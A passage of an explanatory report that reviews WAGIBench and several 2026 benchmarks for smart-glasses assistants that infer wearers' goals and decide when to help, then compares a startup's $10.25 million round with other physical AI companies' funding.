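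For longitudinal context, a model receives written descriptions of up to five real earlier recordings by the same participant, each paired with its goal. For 25 of the 165 scripts, one of these recordings shows the participant acting out the same script on another day. If the participant played white noise at bedtime before, the model can infer that they may want it again. The other descriptions are irrelevant.

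These two inputs are the least realistic parts of the benchmark. A real person's video is paired with a fictional person's calendar, so they match only where the script requires it. The history covers routines but, as Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge, leaves out other useful knowledge, such as whether the wearer is vegetarian.

### Scoring by multiple choice

Each recording comes with two multiple-choice questions. Both offer the reference goal and three wrong answers taken from other recordings. The questions differ in how close the wrong answers are in meaning to the right one, as measured by a language model.

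Suppose the right answer is a search for how to train a dog to sit. The similar wrong answers include searches for uplifting dog videos and for how to look after a tree. The dissimilar ones include playing a guided meditation and adding chicken to the grocery list. Random guessing is right 25% of the time on either question.

This method is easy to interpret, but it sometimes counts a reasonable answer as wrong. In one recording, a person draws a vase. Every human rater who took the question chose a search for drawing tutorials and scored zero, because the reference goal was a search for images of vases and flowers.

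The second scoring method asks the model to write its own answer, because a real assistant has no list of four options to choose from.

### Scoring free answers with a language model

Another language model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, grades each free answer. It gives 1 for "very relevant", 0.5 for "borderline relevant" and 0 for "irrelevant". The grader receives the reference goal and the clues from the script, with instructions not to treat the reference goal as the only acceptable answer.

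To check the grader, the team asked people to watch the videos and grade answers from seven models on the same scale, without seeing the script or the reference goal. The team then took pairs of answers about the same video and checked whether graders agreed on which answer was better, or that the two were equal. The language model agreed with people on 76.8% of pairs, and people agreed with each other on 75.2%. Scoring answers by their similarity to the reference goal agreed with people on only 59.5%.

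So the grader ranks answers about as well as a person does. The check doesn't show that its grades are right on average, because a grader that consistently grades too high could still rank most answers correctly. The team used rankings because people and language models may differ in how strictly they grade. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that one model is better than another than that any model is useful 55% of the time.

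Some individual grades look odd. In one case in Stanford AIMS Lab's *WAGIBench*, an online listing of answers and grades, the wearer takes fish oil after a reminder goes off, and the reference goal is to set a daily reminder. One model suggested checking a lottery ticket, and the listing shows a grade of 1 for that answer. The listing may have paired the answer with the wrong grade, and one case can't establish an error rate, but it is a reason to read individual answers as well as average grades.

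### Results by model

Veerabadran and colleagues tested eight models on the full set of recordings, with all four kinds of input. Qwen and InternVL are Chinese families of open models, Llama is Meta's, and GPT-4.1 is a closed model from OpenAI. Model size is given in billions of adjustable values.

| Model | Size | Multiple choice | Free answers, average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Undisclosed | 87.7% | 0.550 |
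| Qwen2.5-VL | 72 | 87.6% | 0.498 |
| InternVL2.5 | 78 | 86.8% | 0.487 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 | 77.5% | 0.400 |
| InternVL2.5 | 8 | 67.4% | 0.350 |
| Llama 3.2 | 11 | 43.1% | 0.320 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 | 71.5% | 0.247 |
| InternVL2.5 | 2 | 44.2% | 0.213 |

Within each family, larger models did better. Llama's result can't be fairly compared with the others because Llama can take only one image at a time, while the other models received 32 frames from each video.

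Choosing a good answer was much easier than producing one. The smallest Qwen model chose correctly 71.5% of the time, but the answers it wrote earned less than half the average grade of the largest Qwen model's. The small battery in a pair of glasses favours a small model, but in these tests no model with fewer than 70 billion parameters had an average grade above 0.4. A company that wanted the best performance would probably have had to send the wearer's video to a data centre.

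### The comparison with people

People did better than the models, but only on multiple-choice questions about a selected subset of recordings. Eleven raters with no experience of the dataset answered 584 questions, with three raters answering each one. They got 93% right when the wrong answers were similar, compared with 84% for the best model. When the wrong answers were dissimilar, they got 97% right, compared with 91%.

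The subset left out every recording that depended on app data or past episodes, because the raters had trouble reading through so much material. It also included only recordings whose earlier annotators had agreed almost perfectly on the timing and the details. These were unusually clear scenes, so people might do worse on the rest.

*Pause and Think* (Singh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as showing a "massive performance gap" between people and models. The gap was nine percentage points on the harder questions and six on the easier ones, though the best model made more than twice as many mistakes as people did. "Massive" better describes the models' shortfall in free answers, but the team didn't measure how well people would do at those.

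A score of 100% is the wrong standard for guessing someone's intentions from a short video, because people would probably not reach it. In *EgoIntent*, Pan, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested something close to goal inference. Each clip lasted up to ten seconds and stopped just before the outcome of a small step in a task such as cooking or repair. The viewer had to describe the immediate goal, its purpose in the wider task and the likely next action. People scored 70.7 out of 100 on a subset of the clips. When predicting the next action, they saw several reasonable answers in about a third of cases. The scoring differs from WAGIBench's, so the two sets of scores can't be compared directly.

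### Which inputs help

The WAGIBench team also tested models with different combinations of inputs on recordings where a particular type of input mattered. Adding that input to the video improved multiple-choice results by up to 35% and open-ended answers by up to 30%. Audio helped more than app data or past episodes.

An example on Veerabadran and colleagues' project page, *WAGIBench*, shows why audio helps. Using only video recorded on a basketball court, the model suggested sharing a basketball moment with friends. When it had the transcript, which showed that someone was hurt and wanted to find a chiropractor, it suggested searching for a nearby one with appointments available.

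In that recording, however, the speaker says aloud that they should look for a chiropractor online. In another, a person goes through a to-do list and says they aren't sure how to file their taxes. These speakers nearly state their requests, so the model has little to infer. People wearing the glasses alone may talk to themselves less than these scripts suggest, in which case audio would help less.

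The transcripts also caused errors. In one recording, a person said he was looking for his keys, but the speech recognition software missed it and gave the model an empty transcript. In another, the software invented speech. Transcription errors therefore account for some of the shortfall in the models' scores, and a model that processes sound directly might avoid them.

App data and past episodes helped less because most of their content was irrelevant. To test this, the team removed the irrelevant material. Keeping only the relevant app entries improved results by up to 12%, and keeping only the relevant past episode improved them by up to 5.6%. Large models gained less than small ones, which suggests that they were already better at filtering out irrelevant material. Only the large models could handle all four inputs at once.

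The model sometimes inferred the wrong goal even when it had the right clue. In one case, the calendar contained a deadline for a university application, and the reference goal was to look up information about applying. But the video showed a Christmas tree in the background, and the model kept suggesting a search for decorating ideas, even after the team had removed all the other app data.

### What the 55% measures

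The 55% reported by GeekWire is GPT-4.1's average grade, 0.5498, in which a borderline answer counts as half a point. GeekWire follows the paper's summary in describing it as how often the models produced relevant goals. Veerabadran and colleagues' conference poster is more exact, describing about 55% as what GPT-4.1 "scored".

Suppose the model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are very relevant, 30 are borderline and 30 are irrelevant. The total is 40 + 15 = 55 points, so the average is 55%, although only 40 answers were very relevant. Many other combinations give the same average:

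| Very relevant | Borderline | Irrelevant | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0 | 45 | 0.55 |
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 90 | 0 | 0.55 |

The average alone therefore allows between 10% and 55% of the answers to be very relevant, and between 55% and 100% to be at least borderline. These possibilities would make very different products. An assistant that is right 55 times in 100 and useless the other 45 would be annoying, while one whose suggestions are nearly always borderline would rarely be absurd or much help.

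Veerabadran and colleagues give a different figure, about 57% for the best model, in the abstract published with the conference, which lists 363 participants and 3,482 recordings. The abstract probably describes a slightly different version of the data, and the difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

### The wearer still starts the interaction

WAGIBench assumes that the wearer has already signalled that they want something, as if they had pressed a button on the glasses and said nothing. It therefore doesn't test whether an assistant can step in at the right moment, though it is often misread that way. GeekWire described the devices as working out what a person is trying to do "without being asked", and the team's poster calls the benchmark "proactive". Both descriptions are partly right, because the wearer doesn't have to say what they want.

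The wearer has a goal in every recording and the model always has to propose an action, so a model would lose no points for interrupting its wearer every minute. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and say that testing when to act would require a new dataset with more examples in which the right response is to do nothing. Other researchers published tests of when to act in 2026.

An assistant that speaks uninvited may need to be more accurate, as a product, than one that waits for the wearer to press a button. A wearer who presses a button and gets a poor suggestion loses a moment and can ask in words instead, but a poor suggestion that nobody requested is an interruption.

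### Newer models

No WAGIBench scores appear to exist for models released after April 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.1. The newest of the eight open models in the Stanford listing, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, dates from the same month. Several papers from 2026 cite the benchmark but don't run newer models on it. The 55% therefore reflects models from early 2025 and may not be the limit of what AI can do in December 2026.

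Related tests suggest that newer models would do better, but not by how much. In *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent watches first-person video while it uses simulated versions of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps. For example, the wearer might be using tortillas and ask the agent to add the same product to a shopping cart. The agent has to identify the product from the video, find it on the site and change its choice if a later view shows that it was wrong. Of the six models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra completed the most tasks, 87%, and the weakest completed 39%.

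The wearer in this test states a request, so the agent doesn't have to infer one from nothing. But the result shows that a late-2026 model can usually connect a vague request to what the wearer is looking at, which is much of what WAGIBench requires.

Pan and colleagues' results are less encouraging. The best of their fifteen models scored 55.1 out of 100, which is close to WAGIBench's 55% only by coincidence. People who took a subset of the test beat the best closed model on it by 16.9 points. In follow-up tests of four models, three did better with a single frame from the end or start of a clip than with the whole clip in order, and three did worse when also given the preceding 15 seconds. These models seem to have inferred intentions largely from a snapshot of the scene. The fifteen did not include the strongest models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so the results don't show what the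 best systems can do.

### Goal inference in Meta's wider programme

At Meta, goal inference was one component of a larger design. Fung and colleagues' overview describes three kinds of embodied agent: virtual characters, wearable agents and robots. The first version, released in June 2025, already contained the benchmark's main figures of 93%, 84% and 55%.

In their wearable agent, a goal-prediction module infers what the wearer wants, and a planner then proposes the next step. In the recycling example, the planner has little to do because a single search is enough. If the wearer were assembling furniture, the planner would have to track which parts are in place and work out what comes next. WAGIBench tests only the goal-prediction module.

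For the second stage, Meta's researchers were developing world models. One of them, the Vision-Language World Model, learns from unlabelled video and describes in words what an action would lead to. On a test of planning from video, its success rate was 20% higher, in relative terms, than systems that only prompted an existing model achieved. Fung and colleagues also want agents to have a "mental world model" of the user's goals, preferences and intentions.

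Meta has continued this work since Carlberg left. *S-EMBER*, a benchmark the company published in July 2026, tests whether an assistant can recall earlier events from a continuous recording. It contains 388 hours of everyday activity filmed with consumer Ray-Ban Meta glasses, so the footage is more natural than WAGIBench's acted scenes, although the benchmark tests memory rather than goal inference.

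### Carlberg's part in the benchmark

Carlberg is the eleventh of WAGIBench's thirteen authors. In machine learning papers, the first authors have usually done most of the hands-on work, and senior researchers tend to be listed near the end. His position fits a research director who supervised or supported the project, but the paper doesn't describe what each author did.

The paper is dated 28 October 2025, about ten months after Carlberg left Meta, and a note beside his name marks his contribution as work done there. The team finalised its scripts with Llama 3.2, which Meta released in September 2024, so the design of the dataset may date from his last months at the company. GPT-4.1 came out after that, so his former colleagues must have produced the 55% result after he left.

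The benchmark is therefore good evidence that Carlberg knows the problem of goal inference, but weak evidence that Noosphere Labs is working on it. As with his simulation research, the paper and code are public, which limits any commercial advantage. According to the Stanford listing, the data's licence forbids commercial use, so Noosphere Labs would need permission to build a product on it.

Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that future general-purpose models may perform well enough to be usable, because larger models did much better in their tests. If they are right, a startup that offered only goal inference would compete with each new model from the largest AI companies.

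## Deciding when to help: tests from 2026

WAGIBench did not test whether an assistant can decide for itself when to speak or act, which is called proactive assistance. Several research groups published tests of this in 2026. The scores were low, but most of the models tested were small or a generation old by the end of the year.

*AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* divides the problem into inferring what the wearer needs, choosing when to intervene, and selecting what to offer. A system can infer the need correctly and still intervene at the wrong time. Suppose a cook wants to know what to do after frying the onions. If the glasses give the next instruction too early, the cook may add the stock to raw onions. If they give the same instruction too late, the onions will have burned.

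### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of a system's alerts that were right, and recall is the share of the moments needing an alert that the system caught. Suppose a person would welcome help at 10 moments during an hour of cooking. If the assistant speaks 20 times and catches 5 of those moments, its precision is 5/20, or 25%, and its recall is 5/10, or 50%.

Researchers often combine the two into one score, F1:

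F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 33%. F1 always falls nearer the lower of precision and recall, so a system can't score well by maximising one and ignoring the other. An assistant that spoke every second for an hour would have 100% recall but 0.3% precision, giving it an F1 of 0.6%.

High precision is difficult because the assistant should stay silent almost all the time. If it makes a decision every second, it should speak in only 10 of the hour's 3,600 seconds. Suppose it catches all 10 but also speaks in 1% of the other 3,590. That produces about 36 false alarms, so its precision is only 22%.

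F1 also doesn't account for how much each mistake matters. The survey recommends weighing the expected benefit of an intervention against the harm of interrupting. If a useful alert benefits the wearer by B and a false one harms them by C, alerts are worthwhile on average when precision is above C/(B + C). Someone who would accept 20 pointless warnings to avoid one serious burn needs a precision of only about 5%. The same person would probably need higher precision from recipe suggestions, because a good recipe matters less than avoiding a burn.

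### When the assistant already knows the task

Deciding when to help is easiest when the assistant has a list of steps and only needs to choose when to read out the next one. *Great! The Next Step Is* (Andrist, Bohus and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Microsoft, using recordings of people in mixed-reality headsets doing jobs such as making a pin-back button. In the original sessions, participants had to ask for each new instruction. The researchers marked when each step was complete and checked when various AI models would have moved on.

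Suppose someone finishes a step at 10 seconds but doesn't ask for the next one until 20 seconds. An assistant that speaks at 12 seconds saves 8 seconds of the 10-second delay, but one that speaks at 9 seconds raises a false alarm, and the person may abandon the step unfinished.

The table shows some of the results on 1,179 steps. The last two methods use no AI during the task. They wait as long as an expert took to complete the same step, with or without 10 extra seconds.

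| Method | F1 | Steps with a false alarm | Share of possible time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, given video | 0.655 | 47.9% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing when to look | 0.530 | 11.0% | 31.9% |
| GPT-5.4, given one image a second | 0.456 | 20.4% | 32.3% |
| Expert's time | 0.518 | 39.6% | 35.8% |
| Expert's time plus 10 seconds | 0.232 | 18.7% | 23.6% |

The method with the highest F1 raised a false alarm on almost half the steps, which would make it unusable. The second method is more promising. The model estimates how long a step will take, waits that long, and then checks whether the person has finished. But even with an 11% false alarm rate, a ten-step task would include at least one false alarm 69% of the time if errors were independent.

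Few of the AI methods clearly outperformed the clock, which has the advantage of using a recording of an expert doing exactly the same step. Such a recording is unlikely to exist for most household jobs. Andrist and colleagues also left out slower reasoning models because they wanted models fast enough to answer every second.

An assistant should also notice when people make mistakes. *Plan, Watch, Recover* (Kundu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Meta with 700 videos recorded on Ray-Ban Meta glasses. Participants followed scripts for cooking, crafts and repairs. In some scripts, they had to skip a step, swap two steps or use the wrong item, and then correct the mistake. The user names the task at the start, for example by asking for help making an espresso, and the assistant must then choose at each decision point whether to speak.

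The main score is the square root of the product of two F1 scores, one for speaking and one for silence, so an assistant that always speaks or never speaks gets zero. The researchers also ran the test on five older video collections. No model without special training averaged above 0.51 across all six. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.51 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.48. GPT-5.2 scored 0.07 because it interrupted almost constantly.

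Those scores are close to chance. In the glasses videos, speaking was right at 54% of the decision points, so a coin toss would score about 0.50. That balance also makes the test easier than ordinary life, where silence is nearly always right and the same error rates would produce many more false alarms.

Kundu and colleagues did much better with a system of two trained models. One watches the video and decides whether to speak. The other keeps a list of completed and remaining steps, with a description of what the current step should look like. It updates the list only when the first model speaks, which saves computation, but the list goes out of date if the first model misses a mistake.

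Two versions of the system, built on the open models Llama 4 and Qwen3.6, averaged 0.76 and 0.83. Both scored lower on the glasses videos, which the researchers had kept out of the training data. The Llama version scored 0.57 on them, the same as Claude without special training, and the Qwen version scored 0.68. When the researchers gave the Llama version a correct list of steps, its score rose to 0.91, so it recognized what was happening well enough and most of its errors on those videos came from a poor plan.

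The way researchers ask the question may also cause some of the untrained models' trouble. *Ambient @ EgoProactive 2026* (Umapathi, 2026) describes a winning entry in a competition on the same task. Umapathi had the model answer yes or no and compared the probabilities it gave to the two words, instead of letting it write out its decision. This change alone raised the combined score by 0.30. It also lets developers adjust how often an assistant interrupts by raising or lowering the probability of "yes" it requires.

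*PROVIA* (2026) reports results in a more practical way, by first setting a limit on false alarms. Its system looks for mistakes in a known procedure. When limited to one false alarm per ten minutes of correct work, it caught 15% of the mistakes in a set of cooking videos, or 9% under a stricter matching rule. On a second set of videos, under the stricter rule, it caught 2% at that limit and 15% when allowed one false alarm a minute. It still beat the methods it was compared with on that set at every limit.

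### EgoServe: from immediate dangers to habits

In everyday life, the wearer usually hasn't named a task. *Vinci2* (Gong, Yan and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a benchmark for this situation, EgoServe. It covers about 128 hours of first-person video and marks 3,437 moments when an assistant should offer help. It sorts these moments into four time horizons by how much of the past the assistant needs to know.

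Instant help, such as warning someone who is scrubbing a knife with bare hands, depends only on the current scene. Short-term help draws on the last few minutes. Episodic help draws on the whole current task, which can last hours. Long-term help draws on earlier days. In one example, the wearer repeatedly spends long periods holding up a phone to record, and on the second day the assistant suggests an easier way.

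The researchers also built an assistant, EgoMemo, from existing AI models without training any of them further. A vision-language model describes each short piece of video in words, and EgoMemo stores the results in three kinds of memory:

- written summaries at three levels of detail, which for the daily-life videos cover 30 seconds, five minutes and an hour;
- a knowledge graph, which is a network of the people, objects and places in the descriptions and the relations between them;
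- an archive of still images, encoded as numbers so that the system can search for scenes that look alike.

At each step, GPT-5-mini reads the latest description and decides whether it needs more information about the past. If so, it writes a search query, and the system searches all three memories. A vision-language model turns what the graph and the image archive return into a readable account. GPT-5-mini then uses the results to decide whether to speak and what to say.

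An alert counts as correct if it offers the right type of help at about the right time. The margin is 10 seconds either side for tasks guided by an instructor, 25 seconds for cooking and 60 seconds for daily life. These margins are lenient, but the type must match. If an assistant warns about a sharp knife and the benchmark classifies the warning as advice on tools instead of safety, it counts as both a false alarm and a missed moment.

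EgoMemo had an average F1 of 8.0%, compared with 4.7% for GPT-5-mini on its own. The same model made the decisions in both cases, so the improvement probably comes from the memories and the system around them. EgoMemo's results by type were:

| Time horizon | Type of help | Moments | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | Safety alert | 241 | 6.5% | 48.6% | 11.4% |
| Instant | Advice on tools | 510 | 19.1% | 4.7% | 7.5% |
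| Short-term | Next step | 1,214 | 18.7% | 36.3% | 24.7% |
| Short-term | Correcting a mistake | 925 | 22.2% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Short-term | Reminder about an item in use | 127 | 2.5% | 33.9% | 4.7% |
| Episodic | Recalling earlier information | 63 | 3.1% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| Episodic | Reminder of an unfinished task | 88 | 3.5% | 14.8% | 5.7% |
| Long-term | Coaching on habits | 61 | 2.2% | 11.5% | 3.7% |
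| Long-term | Link to an earlier day | 80 | 7.1% | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| Long-term | Improving a routine | 128 | 8.7% | 18.8% | 11.8% |

The overall 8.0% is a simple average of the ten F1 scores, so the 61 moments for habit coaching count as much as the 1,214 for next steps. The individual rows are more informative. EgoMemo caught nearly half the safety hazards, but raised about 14 false alarms for each correct one. Some people might accept that for a serious danger, but they might eventually learn to ignore the warnings. EgoMemo had the opposite problem with mistakes, catching only about 8 of 925.

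Each kind of memory helped a little. The average fell to 6.5% without the knowledge graph, 6.8% without searches of the written summaries and 6.9% without the image archive. The largest losses were in long-term help, but some of them rest on very few cases. Without the graph, the score for links to earlier days dropped from 4.9% to zero, but the full system had found only 3 of the 80 links. The evidence is better for improving routines, where EgoMemo caught 24 of 128 moments with all its memories and 10 without the graph.

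Memory was less useful when the past mattered less. On the cooking videos, GPT-5-mini scored 8.4% alone and 7.2% as part of EgoMemo.

The true precision is probably higher than these figures suggest because of how the researchers chose the correct moments to help. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted them from people's earlier notes on the videos. Two people then watched each video and kept 85% of the drafts. They could reject bad suggestions, such as telling the wearer a video's length when it was already on the screen. But checking drafts is a poor way to find moments that Gemini missed, and an assistant's useful help at one of those moments would count as a false alarm.

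### ProactEgoMem: remembering without being asked

Liao, Kokowski and colleagues (2026), in *ProactEgoMem*, published a narrower test in October. It covers three ways in which an assistant could remember things for its wearer:

- information capture, such as saving the text of a sign or a nutrition label while it is in view;
- state tracking, such as noticing that a tap is still running;
- location tracking, such as recording where someone put down a hammer.

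The test has two levels. At the notification level, the assistant sends one message at the right time. At the intervention level, it has to manage a task from start to finish. For example, it starts a tracker when the wearer turns on a tap, keeps it running until the wearer turns the tap off, and then reports the result.

The researchers tested thirteen models on 300 clips of daily life. Each model received the latest ten frames every second, along with a short record of its own recent actions. These are some of the notification results:

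| Model | Task | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | State tracking | 14.8% | 26.6% | 19.0% |
| Gemma4-31B | Location tracking | 13.2% | 32.3% | 18.7% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | Information capture | 29.6% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Inkling-Small | Information capture | 1.9% | 79.5% | 3.7% |

The best F1 score for notifications on any task was 19.0%. The model with that score caught about a quarter of the moments that called for a notification, and about one in seven of its alerts was correct.

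Inkling-Small, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, had the highest recall, catching 221 of the 278 target moments in this task, but only 19 of every 1,000 alerts it sent were correct. It must therefore have sent more than 11,000 alerts, or about one every two seconds if the clips were of typical length.

Many of those alerts may have been repeats. The scoring counts only one alert per event as correct, so a model that outputs the same label five times gets one correct alert and four false ones. Repetition did cause problems at the intervention level, where Gemma4-31B started 111 one-second trackers in a clip with seven events. Ordinary software could suppress many such repeats, which would improve precision without a better AI model.

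Most models did worse on interventions than on notifications, although the best F1 for interventions, 20.1%, was slightly higher. The models rarely kept a tracker running for the right period. In the best result, the tracked time and the correct time overlapped by an average of only 17.2%.

When a model detected an event that called for intervention, it usually described the event correctly. The final message named the right object and outcome 87.8% of the time, averaged over the models and tasks with a recall above 5%. This figure somewhat overstates accuracy, because an alert counted as a detection only if its meaning resembled the correct answer. Still, it suggests that detection and timing are the main bottleneck, and that the models can explain most of what they detect.

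A test of the stored memories supports the same conclusion. After each clip, the researchers asked questions that the assistant should have been able to answer from what it had saved. In 34 of 36 combinations of model and task, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points higher when the researchers supplied the relevant parts of the video instead of the saved memories. The models got many questions wrong because they had not saved the evidence.

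Even correct alerts tended to be late. Notifications were off by about two seconds on average, and interventions by three. A two-second delay does little harm when the task is to save a nutrition label, but a warning about a hot pan could come too late.

An assistant with a perfect score wouldn't necessarily be pleasant to use. The daily-life clips contain 1,242 events in 16 hours, or about 78 an hour, so a perfect assistant would send more than one notification a minute. The researchers chose clips with plenty to remember, and a normal day would have fewer such events. But people decided which events counted by watching the recordings, and nobody measured whether the wearers would have wanted the notifications.

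*From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026), another benchmark from October, found that twelve models were also better at understanding a video than at offering timely help. Training a small model specifically for this narrowed the gap on several tasks. Together with the improvement at Meta, this suggests that at least some of the weakness comes from a lack of suitable training.

### Whether more context helps

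The evidence is mixed on whether giving the model more information about what has happened helps. EgoMemo improved when it could search its memories, but most of the models that Pan and colleagues retested on EgoIntent did worse with extra footage. These results are compatible because EgoMemo retrieves a few relevant facts from hours or days of video, while the models in EgoIntent received more raw footage and had to identify what mattered.

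A plan can also mislead a model. In the Meta tests, Claude Opus 4.6 spoke up at 72% of departures from the procedure when it had no plan, but at only 28% when it had one. Kundu and colleagues think that a plan makes a model more likely to stay silent just when something has gone wrong. Part of the 72% may have been luck, since a model that interrupts often will sometimes do so at the right time. In Microsoft's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro saved more time when it was also given a record of when the person was reading the instructions, but GPT-5.4 saved less.

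EgoIntent also helps explain why warnings are difficult. To prevent a mistake, an assistant has to predict what the person will do next. All fifteen models that Pan and colleagues tested scored lowest on that part of the benchmark. The best model overall scored 63.6 out of 100 for explaining a step's purpose and 43.8 for predicting the next action.

Those scores are low partly because people have choices about what to do next. One model scored only 30.4 for matching what the person did, but a separate AI judge rated the feasibility of its predictions at 72.7. Although the two scales aren't directly comparable, many of the "wrong" predictions were evidently reasonable. An assistant that warned about every feasible mistake would be intolerable, so it needs to predict which one is likely.

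### What newer models may be able to do

These results don't show the limits of AI in December 2026. EgoMemo used GPT-5-mini, and the models in ProactEgoMem included GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several small open models. The Microsoft and Meta teams used larger models, but these predated the GPT-6 generation.

A more recent result suggests that noticing a relevant change has become easier. In 30 EgoUseBench tasks, the scene changes while the wearer's request stays the same, and nobody tells the agent about the change. The original choice remains correct in half of these tasks, so an agent that always changed its choice would fail.

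Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra completed 83% of these tasks without help and 87% with an alert that the scene had changed. The difference was one task, so the model apparently detected most of the changes by itself. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a weaker model, completed 43% without the alert and 50% with it.

This is encouraging for detection but gives little evidence about restraint. The agent has a request to work from and can check a website repeatedly without bothering anyone. By contrast, an assistant that speaks aloud has to find the important change among thousands of unimportant ones, and each error interrupts its wearer.

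### Battery, delay and bystanders

An assistant that decides for itself when to help has to monitor continuously, which drains the battery even when it says nothing. Designers therefore try to reduce how often a large model processes the video. *Pro²Assist* (Xu, Yang et al., 2026) uses the wearer's head movements and motion in the video to identify when help is likely to be useful. Wearers who start looking around may have finished a step, and a steady head suggests they are concentrating on the current one.

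Their prototype sends data from augmented reality glasses to a separate server for the heavy computation. In a study with 20 people, 90% found it useful, and those unfamiliar with the task agreed most strongly. This is better than one might expect from the benchmark scores. But the system had expert knowledge of each task and a fixed sequence of steps to follow, so the result doesn't extend to an assistant that people use all day.

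Running everything locally avoids the server but can be slow. *ProcAgent* (2026) describes an assistant for assembly and similar tasks that stays silent while the work is going correctly. If the camera and the instructions conflict about what has happened, it lets the user decide. It runs on a local device and takes about 2 seconds to answer a question from text alone, but about 8 if it has to examine an image. That delay is tolerable for a question about which screw to use, but far too long for a warning about a knife. The strongest models might make better decisions, but slow answers can cancel that advantage.

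Continuous video also records people who never agreed to it, such as family members, colleagues and strangers in a shop. Andrist and colleagues warn that employers could also use the technology to monitor wearers and make them work faster. Processing video on the device keeps it off a company's servers, but people nearby still have to trust that the video stays on the device.

Another option is to drop the camera. *Proactive Conversational Assistant for a Procedural Manual Task* (Mahfuz, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a furniture assembly assistant that uses only sound and motion sensors, because video takes more computation and can compromise privacy. But the assistant can't read a label or see where someone left a hammer, and a microphone still picks up other people's conversations. A device could instead turn on its camera only when needed, which would save power and record fewer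 bystanders, but it would have to judge which moments matter while the camera was off.

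## Other physical AI startups and what $10 million can buy

If Noosphere Labs is building an assistant that watches all day and speaks at the right moment, it will need training data, computing power and a device to run it on. The $10.25 million it has raised is a large first round by US standards, but companies that train general-purpose AI models for robots have raised far more.

### Where $10.25 million falls among seed rounds

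If the financing is a seed round, as one startup database labels it, it is well above the usual size. The median seed round was $4.1 million over the six months to July 2026 among software startups that use Carta, a US company that manages startups' share records (Walker, 2026, *Carta Data LinkedIn*). Across the US venture market as a whole, the median seed deal was about $3.0 million in the first half of 2026 (PitchBook, 2026). Hardware startups raise somewhat more than software ones, with a median seed round of $5.2 million (Walker, 2025, *AI and Hardware Lead Hottest Startup Sectors for Seed*).

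The round is roughly at the cutoff for the largest tenth of seed deals. Peony, a company that sells document storage for business deals, has compiled seed figures from J.P. Morgan, PitchBook and Carta. In 2025, a quarter of seed deals exceeded $6 million and a tenth exceeded $10 million. In early 2026, deals of $10 million or more were about 9% of the total and accounted for about half of the money raised.

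Noosphere Labs' funding round looks less unusual beside those of startups in fashionable fields. PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator* tracks a group of emerging-technology deals. Their median size at the pre-seed and seed stages was 3.3 times the overall median. Applying that ratio to the US figure of $3.0 million gives about $10 million. This estimate is rough because the ratio is worldwide and from the year before, but it suggests that $10.25 million may be ordinary for an AI startup with a well-known founder.

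Dowd (2026), in *At early stages of VC, rising round sizes and record-breaking valuations*, writes that early rounds have grown partly because some startups need expensive AI chips or have to pay AI researchers high salaries. Investors also prefer fewer, larger bets than before, so a firm that once invested $3 million in each of three companies might now invest $9 million in one. A round can therefore be large because investors wanted to put in more, even if the product doesn't cost much to build.

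### Seven companies compared

The table compares the round with those of five other physical AI or robotics startups and one business software company, Kanu AI, which shares an investor with Noosphere Labs. All dates are in 2026.

| Company | Date | Sum | Investors named | Product disclosed | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence | October | At least $1 billion, in talks | Avenir and Lux Capital, in talks to lead | AI models that control other makers' robots | None yet |
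| Enigma | 27 July | $71 million | Index Ventures, Ribbit Capital, Conviction Partners | AI models for almost any robot, and a website for controlling robots | Unknown |
| Nidus | 10 November | $30 million | Costanoa, Kleiner Perkins and others | Robotic AI for preparing wire harnesses | Over $1 million in bookings |
| Kanu AI | 30 September | $11.7 million | Trilogy Equity Partners | Software that turns employees' routines into applications | Unknown |
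| Proception | 29 June | $11 million | First Round Capital | Robot hands | Unknown |
| Noosphere Labs | 10 August | $10.25 million | Trilogy Equity Partners, Madrona | None | Unknown |
| Dulo | 18 August | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None, beyond a phrase about hardware design | Unknown |

The sums are not strictly comparable. Physical Intelligence was still in talks when Bloomberg reported on them. The Nidus figure combines two rounds, and the Noosphere figure includes a converted SAFE. Much larger companies' totals are also hard to compare. Investors had already committed $15 billion of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in the spring, according to PitchBook.

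Nidus's bookings are not revenue either. A booking is a signed order, and the company earns the money only as it delivers.

Proception is the closest match in size. Its founder, Jay Li, led electronics for Tesla's Optimus robot and later settled Tesla's trade secret lawsuit against him, according to Popa (2026), in *Ex-Tesla Optimus engineer settles trade secret lawsuit and raises $11M*. Unlike Noosphere Labs, Proception has a definite product and market. It sells only robot hands, to researchers and to companies that build humanoid robots.

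Dulo is the closest match to Noosphere in secrecy. Its founder, Sebastian Thrun, started Google's self-driving car project. He revealed the company's name at the end of a conference talk and said it was very small and in robotics (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sebastian Thrun is building a stealth robotics startup*). Dulo's website mentions a team from Waymo, Google Brain and Stanford, and "foundation models for hardware design". (A foundation model is a large AI model that developers can adapt to many tasks.) This description is more specific than Noosphere's "human-centered physical intelligence", but it doesn't identify a product.

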